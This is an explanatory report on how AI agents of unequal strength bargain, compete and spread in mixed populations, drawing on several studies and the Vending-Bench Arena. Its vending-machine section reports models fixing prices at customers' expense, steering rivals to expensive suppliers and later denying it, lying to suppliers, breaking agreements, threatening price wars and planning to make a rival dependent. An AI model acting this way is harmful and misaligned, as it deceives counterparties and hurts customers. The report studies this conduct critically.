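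Even the same-item figures may be somewhat too high. Models were assigned to people at random, but prices exist only for items that sold, and which items sold was not random. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities, so part of the price difference may come from finding buyers willing to pay more or sellers willing to accept less.

### Losses that people did not notice

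Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Participants also saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

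Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realize they are worse off, but the evidence for this is not as strong as the evidence on prices. Seventeen out of 28 is 61%, and the sample is too small to reliably distinguish that preference from an even split. The average fairness rating could also hide a difference if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, because deals in which Haiku paid too much and deals in which it charged too little would pull the average in opposite directions. The sums were also small. At about $2.50 per deal, a weaker agent would have lost its owner roughly $14 over five or six deals, and people may reasonably have cared more about which goods they got.

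Still, these participants had far more information than an ordinary customer would. Someone who delegates a single sale sees one price and cannot know what another agent would have obtained. The owner of the folding bike could compare $38 with $65 only because the same sale took place several times. Without that comparison, people could miss even a much larger loss and so have no reason to change agents.

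Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but this difference was not significant once Anthropic accounted for their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid slightly more than others, but that difference was not significant either.

The experiment tested one pair of models from a single developer. The participants were volunteers from that company trading with colleagues, and at least one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. There was no all-Haiku market, so the own-copy price for Haiku in the table is an unchecked estimate.

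### Weak sellers and weak buyers

An earlier simulation found effects in the same direction, but they were much larger for sellers than for buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The buyer had a budget, and both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

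To measure the disadvantage, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as weak. They compared only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% higher |
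| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

The retail price probably explains part of the difference between the roles. Two strong agents settled only 6% below it, and agents rarely agreed to exceed it, so a weak buyer had little to lose, while a weak seller could be talked down much further. The office market had no common retail price for each item, which may be why a weak buyer and a weak seller lost about the same there.

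Price differences also understate how much of the surplus shifts between buyer and seller. If the wholesale cost is 80% of the retail price, for example, a seller that accepts a 6.1% discount keeps a margin of 13.9% of the retail price, while one that accepts a 17.4% discount keeps 2.6%. Moving from the smaller discount to the larger one lowers the price by about 12% and the seller's profit by about 80%.

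Some of the weak agents also agreed to deals that were worse than no deal. The prompts told agents to reject such offers, but Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%. Some buyers with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price.

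GPT-3.5 is much older than DeepSeek-R1, so these pairings mix differences in size, training and generation. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by testing six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

### Creating surplus and dividing it

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies supply contracts, whose terms determine the total surplus as well as how it is split, unlike in bargaining over price alone. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. The buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller considers the two equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both earn nothing if they fail.

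The order quantity determines the total surplus, and the payment determines how the pair splits it. If demand is high, an order of 80 units creates an expected surplus of about $2,161. An order of 60 units creates only about $1,795, so the pair loses $366 whatever the payment.

Liang and Xu tested nine models, one from each of three tiers at OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The flagships were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the lowest tier was made up of previous-generation models. When models played against copies of themselves, the flagships created 98.9% of the possible surplus, the middle tier 96.4% and the lowest tier 91.0%.

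The tiers differed more sharply in reliability. In the lowest tier, 19.2% of agreements gave one side an expected loss, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none among the flagships. One buyer offered $2,400 for goods it could expect to resell for $2,161, and described this as a small profit. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B accounted for nearly all of these deals, with rates of 36.2% and 20.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same tier, had a rate of only 2.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers and the other two can't, so the ability to reason may matter more than the tier. But the other two are also the oldest models, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of age.

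The flagships' advantage disappeared when delay reduced the value of a deal. The prompts gave each side a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay. The flagships took 3.25 rounds on average to reach a deal, while the lowest tier took 2.75. After discounting, the flagships and the lowest tier each realized about 65% of the possible surplus.

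Patience, set by the discount factors, had the greatest influence on who got the surplus. Buyers received 71% of it when they were patient and the seller was not, but 40% in the reverse case. Tier, patience, demand and the order of offers together explained only 7% of the variation in surplus created and 15% of the variation in its division. Liang and Xu attribute 66% of the explained variation in surplus created to the model's tier, and 90% of the explained variation in its division to patience.

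The developer mattered too. When models negotiated with their own copies, buyers received 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max buyers received 91%, which could reflect strong buying or weak selling, since Qwen3-Max played both roles. It did sell poorly against other models, keeping 34% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21% against Gemini 3 Pro.

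When a model bargains with a copy of itself, its average payoff across both roles is always exactly half the surplus the two create, however well it bargains. The own-copy benchmark therefore measures only how much surplus a model creates. Bargaining strength can be seen only when different models bargain with each other.

Liang and Xu ran 480 negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, with each model selling in half of them. All ended in a deal. The table averages the published profits over both roles, before any discounting for delay.

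| | GPT-5.2 earns | GPT-5 mini earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each against its own copy | $767 | $716 | $1,483 |
| Against each other | $878 | $621 | $1,499 |
| Change | +$111 | −$95 | +$16 |

This is close to a pure transfer, since GPT-5.2 gained slightly more than GPT-5 mini lost and the total barely changed. GPT-5 mini still earned $621, about 41% of the surplus, and would have earned nothing without a deal.

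A weak seller lost more than a weak buyer, as in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues. Against GPT-5.2, using GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5.2 reduced a seller's profit by $247 and a buyer's by $45.

Flagships from different developers also divided the surplus unevenly:

| Pairing, averaged over both roles | First model earns | Second model earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | $878 | $621 | $257 |
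| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | $873 | $636 | $237 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | $844 | $701 | $143 |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | $794 | $692 | $102 |

Liang and Xu conclude that a developer's bargaining profile can override capability. Their experiments don't quite show this, because every pairing across developers was between flagships. Qwen3-Max may be less capable than Gemini 3 Pro even though both are flagships, and it also created less surplus as the seller than the other two flagships did. A better test would pair a flagship from one developer with a clearly weaker model from another. The results do show that two models sold as top-tier can be nearly as unequal in bargaining as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini.

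### How models lose surplus

When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether one bargained well or the other bargained badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, removed this uncertainty by replacing one side with a simulator. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the simulator has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It follows fixed rules, and a language model only puts its decisions into words. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations. These are some of the results for cases in which a deal was possible:

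| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus when it closed a deal | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
| Rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |

The newer models closed nearly every possible deal, so they differed almost entirely in the terms they got. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro closed more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but settled for much less. GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the possible deals, and even if it had closed all of them on its usual terms, it would have received only 36% of the surplus, less than a one-line rule gets. Capability rankings only roughly predict the order of the results. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, did better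 than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its successor, Opus 4.7.

The tone of the other side's messages caused some of the models' losses. The simulator set its price before it produced a message, so the tone never changed the offer that came with it. All 13 models received less of the surplus, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, in versions where the tone gave real clues to the simulator's stance, even though those clues should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues report that friendly messages led models to concede too much. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest losses despite being the best bargainer overall. The loss shrank when the negotiations used real products with known Amazon prices, presumably because the models could judge offers against those prices.

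Knowing more about the other side often didn't help either. When the researchers revealed the simulator's hidden limit, urgency and stance, GPT-4o-mini's play remained almost as far from optimal as before. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar problem in negotiations between two language models. Agents that were told their partner's preferences described them accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms.

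Opening offers could explain some of the gaps between unequal agents. Opus started at $60 for the ruby and Haiku at $40, and each finished within $5 of its first price. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest bargainer among the flagships in the supply-contract study, typically opened by claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus. A weaker agent might therefore gain a lot just by making a more ambitious first offer. The office market supports this only indirectly, because sellers who named higher asking prices got more for their items but may also have owned better ones.

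### Protecting the side with the weaker agent

The easiest losses to prevent are deals that are worse than no deal. In a version of TERMS-Bench with business accounts, agents had to consider resale value, delivery costs and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of these negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money. It had never broken its limit in the main test, where the prompt stated the limit as a single number. The problem was probably the arithmetic, which ordinary software can do. Liang and Xu consider an automatic profit check for both sides essential for models in their lowest tier, but think lighter monitoring is enough for the higher tiers.

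Such a check guarantees an agent's owner at least the value of walking away but doesn't affect how the two sides divide the rest. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals for narrowing that gap, while warning that a solution is unlikely to be easy. One is to give everyone access to a baseline agent. The other is to issue credentials so that agents can choose to deal only with others of similar capability.

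Project Deal's estimates give some support to matching agents this way, because two Haiku agents would agree on almost the same price as two Opus agents. But credentials based on general capability could miss much of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max would probably both qualify for the top group, and Gemini 3 Pro would still earn $237 more per contract. The credentials would need to measure how well agents bargain with models from other developers, and someone would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

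## Competing shopkeepers in Vending-Bench Arena

In the office market, each sale was a separate bargain between one buyer and one seller. Shopkeepers who sell side by side for a year also have to decide whether to compete on price. If they agree not to, they cooperate with each other at their customers' expense.

### A year at the same location

*Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The model pays a daily fee of $2 for its location, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. According to the prompt, only the model's bank balance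 at the end of the year counts.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Each model uses a human name, and according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the models know that their rivals are AIs but not which ones. A strong model therefore can't tell from a rival's name that it is weak, though it may notice that a rival has run out of stock or pays too much.

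A model that did nothing would spend its $500 on fees in 250 days, so the guaranteed payoff is roughly zero. The final balances below are all in the thousands of dollars, so no model in those games was exploited in the strict sense over the whole year. A model can still earn much less than another, and a particular trade or piece of advice can leave it worse off than refusing would have.

### Why holding a price is a dilemma

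Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In a July 2026 game described by the business magazine Inc. Russia, a model proposed that none of the three sellers charge less than $2.15 for a bottle that cost them $1.50.

Suppose, for illustration, that customers buy 90 bottles a day, always at the lowest price, and that sellers with the same price share the sales equally. Each seller can keep to $2.15 or charge $2.14:

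| Sellers who undercut | Each seller at $2.15 earns per day | Each seller at $2.14 earns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $19.50 | – |
| 1 | $0 | $57.60 |
| 2 | $0 | $28.80 |
| 3 | – | $19.20 |

Each seller earns more by undercutting, whatever the others do, but all three earn less if they all undercut. The first round of cuts lowers each seller's daily earnings only from $19.50 to $19.20, but the same reasoning applies at $2.14 and at every lower price until the sellers reach $1.51, where each earns 30 cents a day. The traveler's dilemma in CoopEval drove prices down in the same way.

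Because the sellers compete every day, the threat of a price war can keep prices high. A seller who undercuts the others gains $38.10 that day. If they respond with a price war that lowers everyone's price to $1.51, the seller who undercut loses $19.20 on each following day, so two days of price war cancel the gain. But the models know when the year ends, so a selfish seller has a reason to undercut on the last day.

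The surplus from holding the price comes entirely from customers. At $2.15 they pay $57.60 more per day than at $1.51, and the three sellers together earn $57.60 more. If higher prices also put some customers off, customers would lose more than the sellers gained. A high rate of cooperation between the sellers therefore harms customers.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival short of stock

In February 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 4.6 against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's report, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In that round, Andon Labs prompted the models to do "whatever it takes" to maximize their balance.

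Opus 4.6 also directed its rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret. Several simulated months later it denied having done so, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. A rival that followed the advice was worse off than one that ignored it. This is closer to sabotage than to a transfer of payoff, because the money the rival lost went to the supplier, and Opus gained only if the rival had to raise its prices or stock less.

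When one rival ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 called the rival "Owen", which was GPT-5.2's pseudonym according to the newsletter Inc.

These sales look predatory, but GPT-5.2 probably did better by buying than by leaving its machine empty. Suppose that Opus had paid $1.00 for an item and the agreed retail price was $2.50:

| | Opus 4.6 earns | GPT-5.2 earns |
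|---|---|---|
| Opus sells at a 22% markup | $0.22 | $1.28 |
| Opus sells at a 75% markup | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.2's machine stays empty and the customer leaves | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-5.2's machine stays empty and the customer buys from Opus | $1.50 | $0 |

On these invented costs, even the highest markup splits the margin equally between the two models. Opus might have earned more by refusing to sell and waiting for GPT-5.2's customers to come to its own machine. GPT-5.2's loss is the difference between what it paid Opus and what its next best supplier would have charged, which can't be calculated from the markups alone. If Opus had earlier sent GPT-5.2 to an expensive supplier, that bad advice would also have made Opus's marked-up goods look like a better offer.

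### Sellers that refused to agree

GPT-5.5 did well without such misconduct. In May 2026, it and Claude Opus 4.7 both finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the Arena, and in June GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes earlier GPT models as the company's example of scoring well without misconduct, and notes that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had used deception and tried to control a competitor's prices through its supplies.

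Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8's games. The model behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but most of the published reasons for its lower earnings have little to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership" upgrade. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales had stopped.

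Honesty may have meant paying suppliers more. Opus 4.7, one of the models that Andon Labs caught using deceptive tactics in supplier negotiations, got prices about half as high, though it may simply have bargained harder.

Opus 4.8 also joined price agreements. After joining one, it raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It warned another seller that they "would bleed out first" in a price war. When it declined to collude, it reasoned mostly about possible punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity.

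Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games in which it faced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 started every price agreement and finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did.

GPT-5.5's refusal may have been profitable as well as right. If two sellers hold their price at $2.15, a third can charge a cent less, sell every bottle and earn the most. It doesn't have to lie to do this, because it never promised to keep its price up. GPT-5.5 may instead have won by paying less for its stock or keeping its machine better stocked. Either way, its success shows that a model can turn down every agreement and still beat one that keeps proposing them.

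Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Its rate of emails about coordination, adjusted for total email, was also more than twice as high, so the greater volume explains only part of the difference in coordination emails. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. By a standard test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

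Fable 5's written reasoning was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". In another case it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Such a plan could transfer payoff for much longer than a single marked-up sale, but Fable 5 finished last, which suggests that its plans did not work very well.

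### Broken agreements in July

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 met in six games in July 2026. Sol proposed the $2.15 price floor, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as its rivals agreed, according to Inc. Russia. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then demanded that the simulated management intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

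TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every email to management got the same automated reply and that no intervention followed, so the complaint could not have worked. The sellers had no one to enforce their agreements, unlike in CT-Bench, where a program carried out the players' contracts. A seller could retaliate only by cutting prices, which hurt that seller too.

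Over all six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These are counts, not rates, so a model that made more agreements had more chances to break them. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games, and it sometimes planned to break its promise while still negotiating. It also became a wholesaler, offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

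| July 2026 | Agreements broken | Final balance, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | about $3,200 |

The balances come from TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article, so they are less certain than figures Andon Labs published itself. TechRepublic gave a much higher balance for Opus 5, $11,182 after a year of competition, but on Andon Labs' leaderboard that is its average when it ran a machine alone. In competition, Opus 5 ended with about $4,200 less and did not win.

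Broken promises don't explain the ranking well. Opus 5 broke nine more agreements than Sol and earned about $400 less. Withholding refunds didn't put Opus 5 ahead either. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over the six games, while Sol refunded $655. If Sol had refunded as little as Opus 5, its lead would have grown by only about $108 per game.

Kimi K3 kept its promises most often, by this count, and ended with less than half of what either rival had. Some of this shortfall probably comes from running the business less well, since Kimi K3 is also missing from the ten best solo results, the lowest of which is $7,343. The two stronger models may have caused some of it too, because undercutting takes sales even from a seller that buys cheaply and restocks on time. Without a game among three copies of Kimi K3, nobody can say how much of the shortfall its rivals caused.

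### Profit as a measure of capability

GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games in September 2026, and none of them colluded. Andon Labs counted about thirty occasions on which Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it. The three models' average balances add up to $26,554, compared with about $17,600 for the July trio, whose agreements kept breaking. The September trio earned more without price agreements, but this doesn't show that refusing to collude raised their earnings, because the two trios were made up of different models.

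The next table compares Arena balances with what the same models earned alone. The solo figures show how well each model runs a vending business. They are not own-copy benchmarks, because a model running the only machine has no one to cooperate with or undercut.

| Model | Round | Alone | With rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
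| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but less in the Arena. The same happened with Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, with Grok 4.7 ahead in the solo runs and slightly behind in the Arena. I would not read much into either reversal, because the Arena gaps are only about $400 and $164, while Andon Labs reports a margin of $2,094 on Opus 5's solo average and $1,338 on GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol's lead of over $2,400 in September is more convincing, since it won three of the four games and also earned the most alone, and Kimi K3's deficit in July is even larger than that lead.

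Within one developer's range, the usual proxies for capability predict these results poorly. Opus 4.8 earned less than the older Opus 4.7, Fable 5 finished behind Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 made less alone than Opus 5. Price is also a poor predictor. A solo year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, yet GPT-6 Sol earned more both alone and in competition. Results also vary with the reasoning setting. Opus 4.8 did much better alone at "High" than at "Max", possibly because longer reasoning filled its working memory faster, so it had to compress its records more often and forgot more.

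The models' conduct changed faster than their earnings. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games, but two months later its successor, Opus 5.5, joined none in four. Different rivals may explain part of this, since a cartel needs willing partners, but Opus 5.5 also rejected the idea in its reasoning. OpenAI's models, by contrast, became less honest. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never been charged for.

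All three September models deceived suppliers. A false statement counted as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which saved the model 35 cents per can. In the Arena, such a lie would widen the gap between two models without taking anything directly from the poorer one. Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals.

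How much these results show about unequal partners depends on the models' goals. According to TechRepublic, the July prompt asked each model to make more money than the others, while the solo prompt asks only for the highest possible balance. A model that wants to win gains as much on a rival by making it lose $100 as by earning $100 itself. For two such models, the game is zero-sum and no longer a social dilemma, so sending a competitor to a bad supplier makes sense even if it brings in no money. The models also knew they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the games more as a source of observations than as a sound basis for comparing how trustworthy the models are.

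## Which models spread in mixed populations

The experiments so far fixed which models met each other. In a real market, users can switch to whichever model earns more, and each switch changes the mix of models that the others meet. A model that profits from weak partners may run out of them as their users switch away.

### When the victims run out

Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology, describes this process. Suppose that S makes up a share x of a large population, W makes up the rest, and partners meet at random. Their average payoffs are

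f_S = xV(S,S) + (1 − x)V(S,W)

f_W = xV(W,S) + (1 − x)V(W,W)

and S's share changes at the rate x(1 − x)(f_S − f_W). S spreads whenever it earns more than W. A model invades if it can grow from a tiny share, which in a large population means earning more against the residents than they earn against each other.

In an invented prisoner's dilemma, S earns 4.0 against W and W earns 0.5. W's copies cooperate with each other and earn 3.0, while S's copies mostly defect on each other and earn 1.5.

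| Share of S | S earns | W earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.98 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| 10% | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| 99% | 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.52 |

S earns 1 point more than W whatever its share of the population, so it spreads until W is gone. By then S earns only 1.5 points, half of what W earned before S arrived. Switching still made sense for each user, because staying with W would have earned them even less.

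A model that outscores its partner may still fail to spread if it earns little when playing its own copies. In the trading game of Wyse and colleagues, Qwen-3-30B far outscored GPT-4.1 when the two met without a contract, but GPT-4.1 earned about ten times as much as Qwen when each played its own copies. In a large population of the two, Qwen would earn more than GPT-4.1 only if it made up at least 88% of the population. With executed trades, GPT-4.1 would earn more whatever its share. These population results are projections from measured payoffs, since Wyse and colleagues did not let either model spread.

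### A shared target

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, measured payoffs in mixed groups and then calculated which model would spread. Their game is a collective-risk dilemma, originally designed to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If they don't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability.

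If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 units unless the catastrophe happens. At a 50% risk, that player also expects to keep 20 units on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only at higher risks.

The five models are inexpensive or mid-range products from different developers, with no clear ranking by capability. The results therefore reveal more about differences in disposition than about strength. With its own copies at a 90% risk, each model did as follows:

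| Model | Groups that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 16.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 2.2 |

Gemini contributed 2 in almost every round. Grok kept contributing long after its group had reached the target. Qwen usually contributed 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups fell just short of the target.

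Qwen skipped the final payment 93% of the time whether or not the group needed the money, so the move doesn't look calculated. Four of the five models, including Qwen, also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lower their payoff.

Measurements from groups that mixed Qwen with Claude Haiku show a free rider running out of partners to exploit. The payoffs below are for a 90% risk, while the success rates pool three risk levels.

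| Qwen players out of six | Qwen earns | Haiku earns | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.9 | 100% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 100% |
| 2 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 93% |
| 3 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 77% |
| 4 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 70% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 23% |
| 6 | 2.2 | – | 0% |

Haiku contributes slightly more than its share, so a group with five Haikus can make up for one missing contribution. A group with five Qwens has little extra to do the same. In a group of six Qwens, each earns less than the 4 units it could have guaranteed itself by contributing nothing. Nobody gains from this loss, so it isn't exploitation.

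### One table or many

Huynh and colleagues projected which model would spread by having an agent compare its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. The more the other agent earns, the more likely the first is to copy the other's model. New models appear so rarely that each one either takes over or disappears before the next appears. The calculation gives the share of time that each model would make up the whole population in the long run.

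They applied this to a population of six, which fills one table, and to a population of 30, whose members play at randomly drawn tables of six. The target rates below are the models' success rates with their own copies, weighted by how long each model would make up the whole population.

| Risk | Leading model, one table | Target met | Leading model, 30 agents | Target met | Target met if every model were equally likely |
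|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen (89% of the time) | 9% | Qwen (100%) | 0% | 76% |
| 50% | Qwen (66%) | 28% | Gemini (100%) | 100% | 75% |
| 90% | Qwen (47%) | 47% | Gemini (100%) | 100% | 76% |

Members of a group all succeed or fail together, so whoever contributes least earns most. When a single Qwen joined five Geminis at a 90% risk, it averaged 9.52 units and the Geminis averaged 9.16. A sixth Gemini in its place would have earned 20 units, but imitation still favors Qwen because it earned more than the others in its group.

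In a population of 30 with one Qwen, each Gemini has only a 5 in 29 chance of being in Qwen's group. The Geminis average about 18.1, nearly twice as much as Qwen. Having one more agent than a single group holds is enough to reverse the order. In a population of seven, a Gemini avoids Qwen's group one time in six, which raises the Gemini average to about 11.0. This matches the full calculation, in which Gemini wins at a 90% risk once the population reaches seven.

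Agents in the larger population are reshuffled and can copy anyone, so they don't form isolated groups. Qwen's failures no longer affect everyone equally, which protects Gemini. Population size changes both the comparison between agents and how newcomers spread by chance.

At a 10% risk, missing the target reduces payoffs too little to protect Gemini from Qwen. A Gemini player expects to keep 20 units after a success and 18 after a failure, compared with 2 after a failure at a 90% risk. Qwen contributes 2 units less than Gemini, so it expects to keep about 19.8 when the group fails at the 10% risk, and it does better than Gemini once failures are common. The best outcome at this risk is for nobody to contribute, which would leave each player with an expected 36 units, so the zero success rate in that row is not a disaster.

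Generous models disappear quickly under either arrangement. At a 90% risk, one GPT-5.6 Luna in a group with five Groks earned 30.6, while the Groks earned 5.8 each. But users would soon abandon Grok because it earns so little, and Luna earns only 16.4 among its own copies.

The mixed-group payoffs were measured in ten games per combination, but the takeovers are projections that depend on which models are available to choose. If Gemini is removed, Luna wins the larger population at the two higher risks. If imitation responds only weakly to payoffs, Luna narrowly leads at one table at those same risks.

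The wording of the prompt may matter even more. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 and its groups began to reach the target. They did not rerun the mixed groups with that prompt, but if Qwen contributed that much there, it would no longer be the free rider.

### Strategies written to order

Models can also write a strategy in advance instead of choosing move by move. Willis, Du and colleagues (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, 2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They converted the strategies into code and played them against each other for 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

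When asked directly, ChatGPT-4o wrote strategies with these average payoffs:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive earns | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative earns | 1.55 | 3.00 |

An aggressive strategy beats a cooperative one in a direct match, 2.09 to 1.55. But it can't invade a large cooperative population, because cooperative strategies earn 3.00 with each other. In a population of only these two types, the aggressive strategy would spread only if its starting share were above 78%.

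The researchers also simulated populations of 12, in which players with higher payoffs were more likely to replace others. When the three types started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies took over in 14% of runs, less than the one third expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players started as aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly their starting share.

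Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. To see whether newer models write better aggressive strategies, one can divide the average payoff of each model's aggressive strategies by that of its cooperative ones. A ratio of 1 means both do equally well. The ratios for the two older models can be calculated from their published payoffs.

| Model | Direct request | Request disguised as a real-world scenario | Rewritten after self-criticism |
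|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
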